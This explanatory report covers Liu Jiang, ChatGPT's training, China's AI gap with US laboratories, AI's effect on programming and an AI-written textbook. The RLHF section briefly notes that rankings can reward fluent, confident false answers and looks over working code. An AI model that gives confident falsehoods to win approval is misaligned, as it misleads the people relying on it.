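# Liu Jiang's commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

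## Who Liu Jiang is and how he explains ChatGPT

Liu Jiang (刘江) is, from memory, a Chinese technology editor and publisher who has commented on ChatGPT and wrote the introduction to 《这就是ChatGPT》, the Chinese edition of a short book by the scientist Stephen Wolfram. These details are unconfirmed, as searches found no text by him and no page about his career. The name is also common, so an article signed 刘江 may not be his. There is therefore no sound basis for listing his posts or writings, explaining why programmers read him, or describing his views on OpenAI's early history, what its models can do, or the risks and regulation of AI.

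The book certainly exists, since Wolfram Media's *Translations* page lists the Chinese edition and links to its publisher and to the online shops Dangdang and JD.com. The page names only Wolfram beside the title, but Liu may still have written an introduction, because a list of translations would often leave out the writer of a preface. According to Wolfram's *A Year in Review* (2023), the English original came out on 9 March 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It has 112 pages and explains how ChatGPT produces text.

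### The basic terms

ChatGPT is a chat product built on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. An early chapter of Wolfram's *What Is ChatGPT Doing ... and Why Does It Work?* (2023) is titled "It's Just Adding One Word at a Time", which describes the mechanism fairly. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or a fragment of one. The program picks a piece, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay.

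The probabilities come from pre-training. Developers have the model predict each next piece of existing text, then adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) to raise the probability it gives to the piece that really came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. The error is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training lowers the average error over an enormous quantity of text, and a model can only get it very low by learning a good deal of grammar, fact and style.

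A model that has only been pre-trained is awkward to talk to. It may well follow a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. OpenAI (2022) described two further steps that turned such a model into ChatGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI then converted the data from InstructGPT, a sibling model trained to follow instructions, into dialogue, mixed it with these conversations, and trained the model on the result.

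The second step was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Trainers ranked two or more of the model's answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a separate reward model that scores answers. OpenAI then trained the chat model further to produce answers that score well. But the scores reflect the trainers' preferences, and a trainer can prefer a fluent, confident answer that is false.

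When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said the model could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user pastes in some code and asks why it doesn't work. ChatGPT says it needs more context and asks what the code is supposed to do and whether there is more of it. OpenAI made ChatGPT free during what it called a research preview so that it could learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses from users.

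## His views on China's position, programming and publishing, and what happened since

No text by Liu Jiang has turned up, so there is no forecast of his to assess on whether China could catch up with OpenAI, on programmers' work or on technical publishing. Other people in Chinese technology took positions on the first two subjects, and those positions can be compared with later events.

### Whether China could catch up

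In early 2023, many Chinese internet users were asking why no Chinese company had built ChatGPT, according to What's on Weibo's *ChatGPT in China*. The question mattered in practice because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, although Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* notes that people could get around the restriction.

*What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* (01.me, 2022) gives mostly financial reasons. Chinese technology companies sell mainly at home, where the market is much smaller than in America and Europe. Software costs about the same to develop however many customers it has, so a company with more customers has more money left to pay developers better and fund research that may earn nothing for years. According to the article, breakthroughs like ChatGPT usually come from such research departments,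 while product departments are too busy with the next release. This is a decent explanation of why an American laboratory got there first, but it gives no reason to think a follower would need very long to catch up.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese company 360, suspected that OpenAI also knew something others didn't. In May 2023 he told Zhang and Yang, in *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, that he would most like to ask OpenAI's founding team why they persisted after the market responded poorly to GPT-1 and GPT-2, and how they trained the model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on what he said were only 100,000 questions. Many companies, he said, had used several million with worse results. He thought the answer to the second question might be OpenAI's most important secret. If he was right, the outlook for China was fairly good, because rivals can rediscover a training method much faster than a country can enlarge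 its market.

The frankest assessment came from Dong Yuxiao, a member of the Tsinghua University group that developed the competing GLM models with the company Zhipu. In his July 2023 slides, *ChatGLM*, Dong (2023) wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed there was still a generation gap (代差) in Chinese research on large models. His timeline dates OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to May 2020 and Tsinghua's nearest equivalent, GLM-130B, to August 2022, a gap of 27 months. Dong reported that GLM-130B beat GPT-3 on several English tests, but he also cited a Stanford evaluation that put its accuracy close to or level with that of GPT-3, which was by then two years old.

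The slides also show that while Tsinghua had a pre-trained model, OpenAI had moved on to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and had also trained models on code and on searching the web. Dong compared these stages to a person's upbringing. Pre-training is like reading books, supervised fine-tuning is like getting an education, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is like learning to fit into society.

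Tsinghua then made some quick progress. On 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, it opened a chat version of its model to invited testers and published ChatGLM-6B, a six-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day. ChatGLM2-6B followed in June, and Dong listed a 572% improvement on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. The figure is less impressive than it looks because the first model started from a low score. A score that rises by 572% ends up 6.72 times as high, and no score can exceed 100%, so the first model must have gotten fewer than 15% of the problems right.

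Chinese commercial products were no further along. That June, Lin (2023) reported in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* that the Chinese models were much alike and had not got past launch events. "Generation gap" was a fair description at that point.

It is less fair now. In an interview that NetEase had carried by March 2026, the interviewer told Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a Chinese AI company, that Chinese models were generally thought to be 6 to 12 months behind the best American ones. Lee agreed that most breakthroughs came from the United States, which has the leading researchers and far more computing power. He argued that Chinese teams are extremely good at engineering and quickly master a technique once someone else has shown that it works. He compared this to landing on the moon, where the first time is the hardest. The interview's example of a Chinese team catching up this way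 is DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that matched a breakthrough OpenAI model at a lower training cost.

On 10 January 2026 the heads of several Chinese laboratories discussed the gap at a summit in Beijing, and they were pessimistic. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated transcript, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie warns that "our gap might still be widening". Chinese companies had become the leading publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But Tang argued that most American models are closed, so beating other open models does little to show how Chinese models compare with the best American ones.

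Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the US had perhaps ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He was at least as worried about how each side used it. He said OpenAI and its American rivals use a huge amount for research on the next generation, while his own team uses most of what it has to serve existing customers. A very similar argument appeared on 01.me in 2022, but it was about profits rather than computing power.

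Scarcity does encourage efficiency. Tsinghua had already found that it could store each of GLM-130B's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 without losing accuracy, which cut the memory needed from about 260 gigabytes to 65 and let the model run on four consumer graphics cards. At the summit Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese company Moonshot, reported that a better training method had doubled what its models learned from a given amount of text. He also said that its K2 model had beaten OpenAI on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, which is evidence against Tang's pessimism. Still, a doubling makes up for only a small part of a tenfold disadvantage, let alone a hundredfold one, and American laboratories can adopt the same methods.

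Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent, made what seems to be the most important distinction. He said Chinese teams are confident of reproducing an approach within months once somebody has proved it works, but are much less willing to work on something like continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its release, because nobody knows whether it can be done. He blamed this caution on the economy, the business environment and culture. Separately, he cited a shortage of advanced chipmaking equipment and too few business customers in China willing to pay for AI. Lin was slightly more hopeful about risk-taking, which he thought was increasing in China. He thought innovation might follow, with a probability that "isn't very large, but it is real".

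The rest of 2026 looks a lot like Yao's description. According to a Chinese essay that ChinaTalk translated in *open models are the united front*, the American company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in early June, and many Chinese models with similar benchmark scores appeared only afterwards. The essay was out by September, so the lag on benchmarks was about three months at most. Benchmarks probably understate the lag, though, because a developer can train for a known test more easily than for everything a customer might want.

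Chinese laboratories have mostly closed the gap that worried people in 2023, and can build what OpenAI built soon after it does. They have not taken the lead, and in 2026 laboratory heads were still naming largely the same obstacles that people named in 2022. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which worsens the shortage that Lin described.

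### What language models do to programmers' work

Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in early 2024 that programming would gradually disappear as a profession. *Industry Voices Differ on AI's Impact on Programming Jobs* (Liu, Liu and Zheng, 2024) reports that several people in the industry disagreed, saying the technology was too immature for that. Li set no date, at least in that report, so his forecast is very hard to refute.

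Dong reported that CodeGeeX, Tsinghua's programming model, was already helping programmers write more than five million lines of code a day in May 2023. The complaint about immaturity was bound to weaken as the models improved, and Tang described how this happened at Zhipu. When the company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, the model could handle many programming tasks, but when users asked it to build the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, the result was full of bugs and did not work. In response, Zhipu collected a large number of programming environments in which a computer can check whether code works, and rewarded the model for code that passed. An answer that merely looks good is much less likely to pass such a check than to do well in the human rankings used to train ChatGPT.

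But the amount of code is a poor measure of how much a programmer's job has changed. A count like the one for CodeGeeX doesn't show how much of the code people kept or whether anyone needed it.

Even useful code need not bring a matching increase in finished software, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that writing code takes up a share *f* of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part *s* times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by a factor of

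1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If writing code were a third of the job and AI made it three times as fast, releases would rise by only about 29%, because finding out what customers need, designing the system, and reviewing and testing changes would take as long as before. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 50%. The real share surely varies by project.

For Li's forecast to come true, AI also has to take over the rest of the job. That may happen, and programming agents already do some of the testing and reviewing. But programmers could produce twice as much code without people getting anywhere near twice as much software. Higher output also doesn't determine what happens to jobs. A company whose programmers become 30% more productive can dismiss some of them, or it can build things that used to cost too much. So far Li has been right about the direction of coding work, but there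 is little evidence here that the profession will disappear.

### Technical books

There is much less evidence on publishing. The most relevant case is Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI*, an introductory textbook from September 2026. An AI model reportedly wrote the text and the course lecturer reviewed it, but this is unconfirmed.

The writing is competent. The first chapter explains that nobody calls a calculator AI because people stop thinking of a task as requiring intelligence once machines do it routinely. It then gives students a way to judge products sold as AI. A teaching platform that only sorts exam questions by topic does nothing more than a database can, while finding the flaws in a student's argument, as some platforms might, normally takes a teacher. The chapter also borrows a four-part table of definitions from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

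If the account of its authorship is right, a university can now produce a usable introductory textbook without paying someone to draft it. That should worry publishers who depend on introductions to well-known subjects, where a model has plenty of earlier books to learn from. The textbook is weaker evidence that a model could write about a new programming tool or an engineer's experience of systems that failed, because much of that material isn't written down yet. If the lecturer took nearly as long to check the text as to write it from scratch, the saving was small. The book also has a guaranteed readership at the university, so it is very little evidence of whether people would pay for one like it in a shop.
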